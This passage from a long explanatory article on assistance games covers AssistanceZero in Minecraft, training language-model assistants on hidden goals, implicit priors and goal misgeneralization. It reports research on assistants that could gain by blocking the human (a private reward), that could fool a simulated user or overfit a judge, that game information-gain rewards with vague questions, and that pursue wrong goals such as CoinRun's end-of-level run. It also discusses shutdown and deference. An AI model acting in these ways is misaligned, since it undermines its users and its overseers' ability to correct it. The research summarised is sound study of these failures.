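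The reward depends on the edit distance d(s, θ), the smallest number of place and break actions that would turn the current state s into the goal. If the players' actions lead to a new state s′, both receive

R = d(s, θ) − d(s′, θ),

which is +1 for a correct action and −1 for a mistake. (The paper's formula has the two terms the other way round, but its description makes the intended sign clear.) Leaving aside the discount, the rewards of a whole game add up to the total reduction in distance. A player therefore can't profit by breaking a correct block and putting it back, as the vacuum robot profited by dumping its dirt. The game also computes the reward from the plan itself, so the assistant earns nothing by merely looking helpful to the human.

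### Why standard reinforcement learning built almost nothing

With the human's behaviour fixed, the game becomes an assistance POMDP. To play the human, the researchers used a network that imitates recorded players. They first trained an assistant with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning method that does no planning. The assistant easily learned to build a house it could see. When it could not see the house, it built 0.0 ± 0.8 per cent of it, and the simulated human did as much work as when building alone.

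The assistant's uncertainty is part of what makes training difficult. Suppose a location should hold either stone or nothing, and the assistant gives stone a probability of p. Placing stone there earns an average of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points, which is positive only when p is above ½. An untrained network doesn't know where blocks belong, so it misplaces most of them. The clearest pattern in its early data is that building loses points and standing still does not. If the assistant stops building, it also stops generating the experience from which it could learn to build well.

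The shared reward makes it hard to tell how much the assistant's own block helped, because each reward also includes the effect of whatever the human has just done. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore tried a private reward, given only for the assistant's own actions. They warn in a footnote that this is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant may gain by preventing the human from acting. If ten blocks remain, the shared reward gives the assistant 10 whoever places them, but the private reward gives it 10 only if the human places none. Without the private reward, though, the PPO assistant either wandered about or kept placing and breaking the same block. Engineers can therefore have a practical reason to abandon the assistance-game objective even when they know that doing so could be dangerous.

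The best of more than twenty PPO variants, which used the private reward and an extra loss term that encouraged correct block types, built 7.2 ± 1.0 per cent of the house. The worst scored −14.4 ± 1.6 per cent, meaning it undid more than it added. Some variants had a loss term that trained the PPO network to predict the hidden house, but none of them built more than 2.8 ± 1.0 per cent. Training a network to predict what a person wants does not guarantee that it will act well on the prediction.

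### How AssistanceZero works

Laidlaw's group suspected that PPO was failing because it had to learn both how to work out which house the human wants and how to act on that from one noisy signal. AssistanceZero separates the two skills. It extends AlphaZero, which reached superhuman play in Go and chess by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The search needs to know what position follows each move and how much reward the move earns. The rules of chess provide both, but in an assistance game the next state depends on what the human does and the reward depends on the hidden θ, so AssistanceZero learns to predict the human's actions and θ.

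It uses a single recurrent network, meaning one with a memory that carries over from step to step, so that its outputs can depend on the whole history h of the game. The network's shared layers feed four output modules, called heads:

- The policy head gives a probability for each action the assistant could take.
- The value head estimates the total reward still to come.
- The θ head gives, for every location, the probability of each block type in the goal house.
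- The human-action head gives a probability for each action the human might take next.

The θ head makes 10^400 possible goals manageable by predicting the block at each location separately. The grid has 1,100 locations with ten probabilities each, so the belief takes 11,000 numbers. These separate probabilities can't represent that the walls are either all brick or all wood, but they are enough to compute a move's expected reward, because the edit distance is a sum over locations. When the human places a brick, the network processes the longer history and can revise its predictions for all the walls at once.

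Before each move, AssistanceZero simulates possible continuations with a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search. At each point in a simulation, it picks the assistant action with the highest value of

Q + c × π × √(visits to all actions) / (1 + visits to this action),

where Q is the action's average result in earlier simulations, π is its probability according to the policy head and c is a constant. This favours actions that have done well so far, and also actions that the policy head recommends but the search has rarely tried. The search then samples a human action from the human-action head, works out the next state and estimates the reward by averaging over the θ head's probabilities. If the head gives stone 0.7 and air 0.3 at some location, placing stone there is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

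The search scores the human's simulated moves using the prediction of θ made after the move, since placing a block is evidence that it belongs there. Each simulation continues until it reaches a history the search has not visited, where the value head estimates the remaining reward. The search then adds up the rewards and updates Q for every action on the path. During training, it runs 100 simulations per move and is more likely to choose actions it has tried more often.

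Training alternates between playing games and adjusting the weights to lower this loss, averaged over time steps:

loss = KL(search ‖ policy head) + 0.01 × (value head − reward that followed)² − 3 log p(θ | h) + λ KL(p(θ | h) ‖ p_old(θ | h)) − log p(a_H | h).

Here KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p log(p/q), which is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they diverge. The term that includes the search trains the policy head to output immediately what the search found by planning. The squared term trains the value head to match the discounted reward that followed. The term −3 log p(θ | h) is large when the θ head gives the true house a low probability, which pushes the head towards probabilities that fit the training houses. The training program can compute this term because it knows θ. The last term trains the human-action head in the same way.

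The λ term is there because the θ head tended to overfit to the houses it had seen most recently. A game can last 1,500 steps, and each training round collects 64 steps from each of 256 parallel games, so the same few hundred houses can supply the new data for more than twenty rounds. The term compares the head's current prediction for a stretch of play with its prediction when that stretch was first played, before it had trained on the answer.

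Suppose the head first gave stone 0.6 and air 0.4 at some location, and memorising the house would raise stone to 0.99. The better fit would lower the loss by 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. It would also raise the KL term from 0 to about 0.46. The weight λ on that term grows from 0 to 30 over training, so by the end the penalty would be nearly 14 and memorising the house would raise the total loss. In a smaller test, the assistant built 18.1 ± 5.1 per cent of the house without the KL term and 25.2 ± 4.6 per cent with it, though the margins overlap.

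### How much the assistant helped

Laidlaw and colleagues tested each assistant on unseen houses with the same simulated human it had trained with. The table gives the margins they reported.

| Assistant | House completed | Human's place and break actions | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8 ± 1.0% | 200 ± 3 | – |
| PPO | 71.6 ± 1.0% | 203 ± 3 | 0.0 ± 0.8% |
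| PPO without memory | 72.4 ± 0.9% | 200 ± 3 | 2.2 ± 0.7% |
| PPO without memory, private reward | 74.0 ± 0.9% | 200 ± 3 | 3.5 ± 0.7% |
| PPO without memory, private reward, extra block loss | 74.1 ± 0.9% | 191 ± 3 | 7.2 ± 1.0% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8 ± 0.9% | 158 ± 3 | 27.0 ± 1.5% |
| AssistanceZero, no search in testing | 80.2 ± 0.9% | 158 ± 3 | 27.3 ± 1.3% |

With AssistanceZero's help, the simulated human took 42 fewer actions per house and ended up with a more complete one. AssistanceZero needed memory to do this. A version without it built −0.6 ± 5.2 per cent of the house, as one would expect when the evidence about θ is spread over many past moves.

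For the remaining experiments, the researchers used a simulated human that combines imitation with planning. They compared AssistanceZero with two assistants trained by Minecraft versions of the usual methods, pretraining and fine-tuning. To pretrain an assistant, they generated 10,000 games in which a simulated human built houses, removed the house plans from the data, and trained a network to predict the human's next action. At a low sampling temperature, the network builds only when it is confident about what the human would do, like a code-completion tool. They then fine-tuned this network on recordings of an expert human assistant, trying 540 combinations of training settings. The pretrained assistant built 2.3 ± 0.5 per cent of the house and the fine-tuned one 2.9 ± 0.3 per cent. AssistanceZero built 26.0 ± 3.3 per cent and reduced the human's actions from 245 ± 4 to 179 ± 11.

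The fine-tuned assistant learned from nine recorded games with the expert, while AssistanceZero played about eight million steps in simulation. This difference is partly the point of the method, since simulated play is much easier to get than expert play. But the comparison doesn't show how imitation would do with far more demonstrations. The researchers also didn't compare AssistanceZero with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which they hope assistance games will replace. They considered that method hard to apply because raters would have to judge single actions, and more than half of an assistant's actions are movements.

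Sixteen people then played with the assistants. Each built one house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human assistant, in an order that varied from person to person. Nobody told them which assistant was which. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they gave the fine-tuned assistant 1.7 ± 0.3, AssistanceZero 3.1 ± 0.4 and the human expert 4.0 ± 0.5 (90 per cent confidence intervals). They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. The sample is small, but the result is some evidence that what the network learned with a simulated partner carries over to real people and unfamiliar houses.

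### What the policy head learned

In testing, the assistant built about as much of the house without search (27.3 per cent) as with it (27.0 per cent). With search, ordinary code computes an expected reward from the θ head's probabilities, so at least part of the assistance-game calculation is visible. Without it, the policy head chooses each action directly, and no step in the program uses an explicit belief. The search's objective then affects the assistant only through its trained weights, which is the situation in Shah's objection.

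The result shows that a network can learn to act as if it were planning under uncertainty about θ, but it is less clear how the network does this. The policy head and the θ head draw on the same shared layers, so the policy head probably has access to something like a belief about θ. But it might instead rely on learned habits that work on houses, such as digging inside any closed outline. The two explanations predict the same behaviour on most houses in the collection. One way to test them would be to edit the network's belief and see whether its actions change to match. This would be unusually easy here because the θ head already gives a readable estimate of the plan, but Laidlaw's group does not report such a test.

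The training resembles a case that suits Russell's argument from Occam's razor, because the policy head learns by imitating a procedure that maximizes expected shared reward under a belief. The match with the search is encouraging, but it was measured in test houses from the same collection as the training houses and with the same simulated human, so it shows little about behaviour in unfamiliar conditions.

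There is also no proof that AssistanceZero finds the best policy for its game. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* gives such guarantees for a simpler, repeated game. It measures success by how far the players' total reward falls short of a fixed fraction of what the best pair of policies would have earned in hindsight. Its algorithms cover both players, so the human must also learn by a set procedure, which real people may not do.

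### Corrections without an off switch

In the Minecraft experiment, the assistant comes closest to deference when it responds to corrections. In one video published by Laidlaw and colleagues, it has built the stone walls of a house one block too high. The human breaks one of the extra blocks, and the assistant helps break the rest. Participants in the study particularly praised this ability. An assistance game should produce this behavior, because the human's action is evidence about θ and the assistant changes its plan accordingly.

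To correct a machine, a human needs a move that it will interpret correctly. In Lazarski and Fisac's block-building example, the human could not correct a robot that modelled her as a perfect builder working alone if it gave the true shape an initial probability below ⅓. Her only useful moves were to place a block at the side or on top. A Minecraft player can also break a block, which she would have little reason to do if the block belonged there, so she can object more clearly.

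An assistant that changes its plan after a correction won't necessarily let a human stop it. Laidlaw's group reports no test of shutdown or deference in the main text or appendices. In their game, the human cannot switch the assistant off, and the assistant cannot announce an action and wait for approval.

The game would also give the assistant little reason to wait even if it could. A wrong block loses a point, but breaking it earns the point back. Training used a discount factor of 0.95 per step, so a correct block placed twenty steps from now is worth 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36 of one placed immediately. Suppose the assistant is 70 per cent sure that stone belongs at a location, and that otherwise the location should stay empty. Placing the stone now is worth 0.4 on average. Leaving the location to a human who would fill it correctly twenty steps later is worth 0.7 × 0.36 ≈ 0.25. A good player would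 therefore usually build first and fix mistakes later. Testing deference would require a game in which some mistakes are permanent and the human can halt the assistant, and the researchers would need to know in which states waiting is the better choice.

### From houses to conversations

Laidlaw and colleagues propose training language models in the same way. The human's and assistant's chat messages would be the actions, and the conversation so far would be the state. θ would be a written task description drawn from a large collection. A language model, perhaps trained further on real chats, would be told to act as a person with that task, and another would judge at the end whether the task was done.

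The researchers expect two benefits. First, an assistant that scores well only if it completes a hidden task over several messages has a reason to ask clarifying questions. Second, an assistant that fools the simulated human into thinking the task is done still scores poorly, because the judge can see the task description. In a coding game where θ is a set of tests, hiding some of the tests from the human would give the assistant a reason to look for bugs she would never notice. The second benefit depends on the judge being hard to fool, and the researchers assume a judge as capable as the assistant.

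The Minecraft game has had at least one successor, an open-source demo described in Gensyn's *Introducing BlockAssist*, which has the same set-up and learns from a player's actions. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), who cite AssistanceZero, made the closest attempt at the language-model version in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They took real conversations between people and chatbots and had a language model summarise what each person wanted. A simulated user saw the summary, the assistant saw only the messages, and two judge models that also saw the summary scored the whole conversation, which could run to five exchanges. The researchers trained a small assistant, with three billion weights, by a model-free method, without the tree search or the θ head. The simpler method may have worked because the assistant started as a pretrained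 language model and could already write useful replies before this training.

Suh and colleagues varied the simulated user and kept everything else the same. When it was a language model told to play a user, training made no difference that real people could detect. In a study with 283 participants who wrote blog posts, stories and personal statements, the trained assistant won 50.6 per cent of comparisons with the untrained one (95 per cent interval 46.5 to 54.9). When the simulated user had first learned from real users' messages, the trained assistant won 58.1 per cent (54.3 to 61.8). Training in a game with a hidden intent can therefore help real users, but the gain depends heavily on the simulated human. The main measures were people's preferences, checklists and judges' scores, which don't show whether the assistant asked more questions. Suh and colleagues also changed judges for one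 of their main tests, because an assistant can overfit to the biases of the judge used to train it. Such overfitting could also weaken the proposal's defence against deception.

*Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) is a more direct test of the incentive to ask. A simulated user asks an ambiguous question with one interpretation in mind. The assistant can ask which interpretation the user means, give one answer, or give several answers that cover different interpretations, and it earns reward when the user ends up with the right answer. The best choice depends on how much a question or a list of answers would improve expected accuracy, much as the value of a question in an assistance POMDP depends on how much the assistant's improved beliefs would increase expected reward.

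The incentive can also produce useless questions. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) rewarded an assistant for how much it learned from a simulated user with a hidden goal. The user revealed the next part of the goal in response to any vague request for more information, so the assistant soon did little but repeat such requests. This earned high rewards in training but failed on harder tasks that needed precise questions. Training with a stricter simulated user fixed the problem. The assistant had found a good strategy for the user it was given, so the fault lay in the model of the human and in rewarding information instead of results, not in the network learning a goal other than its training objective.

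Questions also take up the user's time, and a game that ignores this will reward asking too many. In *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026), the reward is the quality of the finished task minus a penalty for the number of turns and the length of the messages. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), researchers trained assistants on tasks with parts of the specification withheld and a limited number of exchanges, then measured the quality of the work and the burden on real users. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) includes this burden in a formal conversational assistance game.

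Some newer simulated users also rate the assistant. Those in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) evaluate each of its turns from the user's point of view. Training assistants on these ratings would reward approval again, which Laidlaw's proposal tries to avoid by having the judge score performance on the hidden task.

A related Berkeley project, which like AssistanceZero involved Anca Dragan, approaches deference without inferring θ. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) argue that training on an inferred reward often encourages assistants to finish tasks by themselves when they should hand important decisions to the person. They instead trained a language model, using only existing text, to maximize the person's empowerment, meaning her ability to bring about the changes she wants. In a study with 18 participants, people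 preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78 per cent of the time. It made 38 per cent fewer suggestions, and people accepted them at a 31 per cent higher rate. An assistant trained this way defers because doing so leaves the person more options, so it may still have reason to defer after it has worked out what she wants.

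## How training data sets the network's assumptions about what people want

Training a network on an assistance game requires a set of hidden goals, such as the house plans that Laidlaw and colleagues used or the intents that Suh and colleagues took from real chats. The designer of an explicit solver has to state a prior over θ, the hidden goal, before play begins. A well-trained network instead has an implicit prior, meaning that it behaves as if it held a prior matching the mix of goals in its training.

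### How sampled goals become a prior

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, give the general argument for networks with a memory that train on many related tasks. In an assistance game, the training program draws a goal θ with probability p_train(θ), and the human model acts on it. The network receives the history h of the game so far and outputs a probability q(θ | h) for every goal. Its loss is −log q(θ | h) for the true θ, the same kind of loss that trains AssistanceZero's θ head. Averaged over training games, the loss is

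Σ_h p(h) Σ_θ p(θ | h) × (−log q(θ | h)),

where p(h) is the share of games with history h and p(θ | h) is the share of those games in which the goal was θ. For each history, the output with the lowest average loss is q(θ | h) = p(θ | h). Suppose that 70 of every 100 games with a certain opening have a brick house as their goal and the other 30 a wooden one. A network that gives brick a probability of 0.7 after that opening has an average loss of 0.61. With 0.5 the loss would be 0.69, and with 0.9 it would be 0.76.

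Bayes' rule gives the shares themselves:

p(θ | h) ∝ p_train(θ) × π_H(a₁ | s₁, θ) × … × π_H(a_t | s_t, θ).

The product runs over the human's actions. The assistant's actions drop out because it chose them without access to θ, and the state transitions drop out because they depend only on the state and the actions. The result is the posterior that an exact Bayesian solver would compute with p_train as its prior and the simulated human as its human model.

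A network trained only on reward, with no output for θ, picks up the same prior. After history h, an action's average reward across training games is the sum of its rewards under each θ, weighted by p(θ | h). The policy with the highest training reward therefore solves the assistance POMDP with p_train as the prior. The network need not represent p(θ | h), and different priors can lead to the same best policy.

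All this depends on the network being able to represent the best answer, which requires a memory large enough to hold whatever matters in the history. Training must also reach the minimum of the loss over enough sampled games, and the history must be one that training games produce. Ortega and colleagues note that on other histories accuracy depends on how the network generalises, and the network can be badly overconfident.

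Ortega and colleagues' simplest demonstration uses a coin of unknown bias. If every bias is equally likely, a Bayesian predictor that has seen n heads in t flips gives the next flip a probability of (n + 1)/(t + 2) of landing heads, so it only needs to count heads and tails. They trained a small recurrent network to predict flips in sequences of ten, without explicitly teaching it to count. When they plotted its memory states, these formed a grid that closely resembled a table of head and tail counts.

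### A goal that training left out

Suppose 90 per cent of training games have goal A and 10 per cent have goal B. A new user wants C, which never appeared in training. She takes an action that an A user would take with probability 0.01, a B user with probability 0.2 and a C user with probability 0.9, then repeats it. The table compares a network that has fully learned this training mix with one whose training included C in 1 per cent of games.

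| Goal | Training without C: prior | After one observation | After two | Training with C: prior | After one observation | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 31% | 2% | 89% | 23% | 1% |
| B | 10% | 69% | 98% | 10% | 53% | 33% |
| C | – | – | – | 1% | 24% | 66% |

If C is missing from the training games, the network assigns B a probability of about 98 per cent after two observations, because B's weight is 0.1 × 0.2² = 0.004 and A's is 0.9 × 0.01² = 0.00009. More behaviour of the same kind raises the probability of B further, even though B is the wrong goal. If C appears in 1 per cent of the training games, its weight is 0.01 × 0.9² = 0.0081, about 66 per cent of the new total.

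The error also affects deference, as in the off-switch game when the list of possible values omits the one under which an action is harmful. Suppose an action is worth +10 to a user who wants A or B and −50 to one who wants C. Without C on the list, the expected harm N is 0 and the machine gains nothing by waiting. With C, N is about 33 and the expected benefit P is about 3.4, so switching itself off is better than acting, and waiting is better than either.

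Bayes' rule cannot correct for a missing goal. The two observations had a probability of only about 0.004 on the network's assumptions, which is a hint that something is wrong, but the rule divides by that number to make the posterior add up to 1, so the posterior doesn't show how unlikely the observations were. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) describes the general problem that agents trained on many tasks until they are Bayes-optimal are neutral towards ambiguity, meaning that they act in a new situation as if they knew the odds. The paper changes the training procedure so that agents act differently when they lack knowledge, and the change worked on standard decision-making experiments. A network trained this way might wait when a user fits none of its goals, though it would no longer solve the assistance game exactly.

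### How closely networks follow the theory

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, compared recurrent networks with exact Bayesian solutions on small problems, using ten prediction tasks and four bandit tasks. In the bandit tasks, an agent repeatedly chooses between two slot machines with unknown payouts. They drew new hidden parameters for each 20-step episode and trained ten networks per task. The trained networks' predictions and winnings were almost indistinguishable from those of the exact solutions.

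Mikulik and colleagues also compared the internal states of the Bayesian agent and the trained network. They gave both the same observations and trained another network to translate one agent's internal state into the other's. If the translated state led to the right output, one agent could stand in for the other. The Bayesian agent could stand in for the trained network very well, but the reverse was less accurate, probably because the network stores more information than it needs. For example, the Bayesian agent treats heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads as the same evidence, but a network may store them as different states. Mikulik and colleagues warn that the match holds when the optimal policy is among those the network can represent and training converges to it, and that either condition may fail in complex tasks.

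The derivation above treats p_train as the distribution from which the training program draws goals. If the program draws from a fixed list, a network that minimised the loss exactly would give every goal outside the list a probability of zero. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023) tested whether transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, behave this way. Each task was a hidden rule relating inputs to numbers, which the network had to work out from examples. With up to about 64 rules in training, the network matched the Bayesian solution for those rules and failed on new ones. With many more rules, it usefully departed from the Bayesian solution for the training list and solved new tasks too. For small transformers the change came at about 2,900 rules, above which training went much as it did with an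 endless supply of new rules.

The Minecraft assistant recognised test houses that were not in its training collection, which a strict Bayesian with that collection as its prior could not have done. The implicit prior of such a network is a smoothed version of the training mix. The smoothing comes from the network and the training method, and nobody chose it. The smoothed prior may include a house with an unusual roof but not a bridge.

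Other departures from Bayesian inference do harm. Language models can pick up a pattern from examples in their prompt with no change to their weights. Some researchers have proposed that this ability, called in-context learning, approximates Bayesian inference. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a consequence of that proposal called the martingale property. When the order of the data carries no information, a Bayesian cannot change her forecast, on average, by imagining further data. Suppose she starts with all biases equally likely and sees 7 heads in 10 flips. She then gives the next flip a probability of 8/12 = 2/3 of heads. If she imagines that flip, her forecast becomes 9/13 after heads and 8/13 after tails, which averages to 2/3 × 9/13 + 1/3 × 8/13 = 2/3.

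Falck and colleagues gave six language models, from Llama 2 to GPT-4, real data and had them generate more, to test whether their predictions stayed the same on average, as a Bayesian forecaster's should. After seeing 50 coin flips, most models other than GPT-4 passed over 25 generated flips, but they often drifted over 100. On numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test, and GPT-3.5 departed from the Bayesian forecast in other settings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on a made-up medical task written in words. An assistant with this flaw could become surer of what a user wants by simulating the rest of the conversation, even though the user has given it no new evidence.

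Some drift over a long run is unsurprising. If a model slips on 1 per cent of steps, the chance of at least one slip in 100 steps is 63 per cent. Falck and colleagues designed their tests to tolerate occasional errors for this reason. The models are also several generations old and weren't trained for this sort of inference. The failures show that training a model to predict a lot of text doesn't by itself give it coherent beliefs. They are weaker evidence about a network trained specifically to infer goals.

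### Teaching a language model to update

A language model picks up assumptions about people from the large amount of human writing it is trained on, before anyone trains it as an assistant. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) measures how well such models adapt to one person. In each of five rounds, a model recommends one of three flights to a simulated user, who then reveals which flight she prefers. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and the user's θ is a weight for each feature. There are 624 possible users, all equally likely. That is few enough for exact Bayesian inference, so the researchers also built a Bayesian Assistant that keeps a probability for every possible user.

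The Bayesian Assistant predicted the user's choice on new sets of flights 58 per cent of the time after one round and 81 per cent after five, where chance is 33 per cent. Gemma 2 9B, a language model from Google, scored 37 per cent after both one round and five. People who played the assistant improved from 39 to 47 per cent over the same rounds.

Qiu and colleagues then trained copies of three models further in two ways. Some copies learned from conversations in which the assistant always recommended the flight the user wanted. Others learned from conversations with the Bayesian Assistant, which often guesses wrong in early rounds. The table gives accuracy after the first and fifth rounds.

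| Model | No further training | Trained on correct answers | Trained on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% → 37% | 50% → 61% | 57% → 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% → 38% | 48% → 62% | 57% → 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% → 37% | 43% → 53% | 55% → 68% |

The Bayesian Assistant's guesses, though sometimes wrong, teach the network better than right answers do. In theory, training on right answers should also lead to Bayesian predictions, since the derivation above minimises log loss on true outcomes. But the theory assumes full optimization on plentiful data, and Qiu and colleagues used ten conversations per user, 6,240 in all. A correct answer in an early round reflects preferences that nobody could yet have inferred, so a small sample of such answers is noisy training data. The Bayesian Assistant's guess has already averaged over everyone the user might be. The gap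 between the two columns probably shows how far ordinary training can fall short of the theory.

The skill carried over to other domains. Without any training on hotels, the Gemma model that had copied the Bayesian Assistant reached 66 per cent on hotel recommendations, against 53 for the one trained on correct answers and 37 for the original. In a simulated web shop with real products, where no one could write down the space of preferences, the three models reached 73, 61 and 54 per cent. Although these tests measure inference about preferences and not motive, the results are encouraging for assistance games, because an exact solver of a small game may be able to teach a network something useful in a game too large to solve.

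The experiment with real people showed what the untrained models assumed about users. Qiu and colleagues recruited 500 participants, who first stated their preferences and then chose flights. After one interaction, the untrained models predicted these people's choices well, but further interactions did not improve the predictions. The researchers attribute this to real travellers having predictable tastes, such as a liking for low prices, which the models already assumed. The same assumption was nearly useless for simulated users, who were as likely to prefer expensive flights as cheap ones. A user with uncommon tastes is like the user who wants C, except that the language model may give her tastes a small probability, while the earlier network gave the other user's preference none.

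### Reading out what a network assumes

If a network has a θ head, that head's output at the start of each game, before the network has observed the human, shows part of the network's implicit prior. Most networks have no such output, so researchers have to infer the prior indirectly.

One way to find out what a language model has inferred about a user is to ask it. Qiu and colleagues had a simulated user ask the model questions such as how much she cared about price on a scale of 1 to 5, then calculated the best flight from the answers. This generally gave better recommendations than asking the model for a flight directly, so the models could report information about the user that they did not fully use when recommending flights.

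The probability that a language model assigns to a sentence describing a goal could also serve as the prior for that goal. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, which has a language model propose what a user might want, rejects this approach because such probabilities often shift with irrelevant features like typos and the length of the text. "She wants a quiet hotel" and a longer sentence with the same meaning would get different priors.

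A tester can also learn about the network's prior from how much evidence it takes to change its choices. In the earlier example, one observation multiplies the odds of B over A by 0.2/0.01 = 20. If a network favours A at first and B after one observation, its prior odds for A were below 20 to 1. This inference requires knowing the human model the network has learned, because choices depend on the product of the prior and the likelihood, and many pairs have the same product. If the network treats the observation as only five times likelier under B, the same switch implies prior odds below 5 to 1.

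Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, fitted linear probes to the Gemma models from the flight task. The probes used weighted sums of a model's internal numbers to predict the Bayesian Assistant's belief about each of the user's preferences. They recovered this belief from the middle layers of both trained models, more accurately from the one that had copied the Bayesian Assistant, but recovered almost nothing from the original model.

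A probe can find information that the network doesn't use, so the researchers also edited the network's belief. For each feature, they averaged the internal states from 500 examples with a strong preference in one direction, such as for low prices. They blended this average into the network's state across eight layers and more than 30 positions in the text. A network that uses its belief should then change its recommendation when the Bayesian Assistant would, and otherwise keep it. The model that had copied the Bayesian Assistant did this 77 per cent of the time, with both kinds of case given equal weight. The model trained on correct answers did so 52 per cent of the time, close to chance. Adding a random vector of the same size barely changed the recommendations.

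This kind of test could show whether the Minecraft assistant plans from a belief about the house or from habits. In the flight task, how closely a model's recommendations followed its belief depended on the training signal, although both models had learned the same task and started from the same weights. When the researchers took the belief from the model trained on correct answers and used ordinary code to calculate the best flight from it, agreement with the Bayesian Assistant rose from 69 to 78 per cent. For the other model, it rose only from 84 to 86. The model trained on correct answers had learned things about the user that it did not use, so its belief did not fully determine its recommendations.

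### What a designer can and cannot settle

A designer who generates the training goals controls their proportions, and so, approximately, the network's prior. She can also set aside a share of games for goals that she thinks nobody is likely to have. If 1 per cent of games have unusual goals, a network that learns the mix perfectly has an average loss on ordinary users at most about 0.01 higher than before, because their goals keep 0.99 of their former weight in the prior. For a user with an unusual goal, the benefit can be large. Ortega and colleagues cite a standard bound, by which a Bayesian predictor's total extra log loss, compared with a predictor that knew the goal θ from the start, is no more than −log p(θ). For a goal with a prior of 0.01, the limit is 4.6 however long the game lasts. For a goal with a prior of one in a million it is 13.8, and for a goal with a prior of zero there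 is no limit.

In the example, each observation multiplies the odds of C over B by 4.5, so C would overtake B after eight observations even with a prior of one in a million. A trained network may not make this switch, because a goal that turns up once in a million games will appear only a few times in a run of several million, and the network may learn almost nothing from it. A reserve large enough for an exact solver can therefore be too small for a network. The regression experiment suggests that variety helps too, since the networks there handled new tasks only after training on thousands of different ones. A reserve of a few odd goals, repeated often, might teach the network those goals but little about handling odd goals in general.

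The designer has less control over a language model's expectations, because she can choose the examples for the later stages of training, but the earlier expectations come from text that nobody selected to represent what users want. Qiu and colleagues found that the prior they gave the Bayesian Assistant mattered little to how well training on its examples worked with simulated users. This result doesn't show which expectations from the text survived the training.

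Inspecting the weights won't settle this either. They contain no list of goals, and Ortega and colleagues note that training runs from different random starting points can produce differently organised memories, so there is no standard layout to look for. Researchers also have to choose what a probe looks for. Tsvilodub and colleagues could fit their probes because they knew the four features of a flight and the exact Bayesian belief about each. If a model had also formed a belief about the user's wish for legroom, the probes would have missed it.

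The two networks in the example, one trained with C and one without, would be hard to tell apart by testing. Before the user does anything, their probabilities for A differ by one percentage point, and they would give nearly the same answers for most behaviour by A and B users. To see the difference, a tester has to test them on behaviour like a C user's, which she can only do on purpose if she has thought of C.

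## Networks that learn the wrong goal from a correct reward

A goal that is missing from training, like C in the last example, leaves a network with a wrong belief about its user. Gaps in training can also leave a network with a wrong goal of its own, even if every reward it received was correct. The standard demonstrations of this failure, called goal misgeneralization, date from 2021 and 2022 and mostly involve small game-playing networks. They are old compared with current systems, but training still selects networks the same way.

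### A coin at the end of every level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reported the first experimental demonstrations. The researchers used PPO to train networks on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent still avoided the enemies but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

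A later repeat of the experiment, in *CoinRun* (2023), suggests that the coin had little effect on the trained agent's behaviour. The agent got the coin in 59.1 per cent of test levels. A scripted player that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.5 per cent, because the coin often lay in its path. The trained agent's small advantage may come from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

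A wrong goal can succeed in training because it correlates with the reward there. Langosco and colleagues expect networks to prefer such proxies when the proxies are simpler than the intended goal or give more frequent feedback. In one of their experiments, an agent earned reward for opening chests, which required keys. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Another agent was trained to reach a yellow line, which left open whether colour or shape mattered. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem 89 per cent of the time.

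A single network can learn two wrong goals at once. PPO trains an actor, which picks the moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward. In CoinRun, the critic gave high values to positions at the end wall whether or not a coin was visible. When the researchers made the wall passable, the actor ran through it in all 114 cases and kept going right, although the critic rated the position just before the wall highest. AssistanceZero similarly has separate policy and value heads, which could also generalize differently.

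Langosco and colleagues distinguish a wrong goal from incompetence by testing whether an agent's movements are better explained by pursuit of some reward function or by a fixed device with no goal. They count a failure as goal misgeneralization if the agent scores badly on the intended reward but its movements are more probable under the first explanation. On a small grid, this test gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent walking to the goal's old location was pursuing a goal, and about 0.07 for one that had memorized a route and got stuck. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds.

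### Asking and following for the wrong reasons

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, extended the idea beyond reinforcement learning. By their definition, a network misgeneralizes its goal if it could do the intended task in a new setting with little extra training, but its behaviour there fits some other goal. The network need not represent that goal internally. Two of their examples involve behaviour that an assistance game is meant to encourage.

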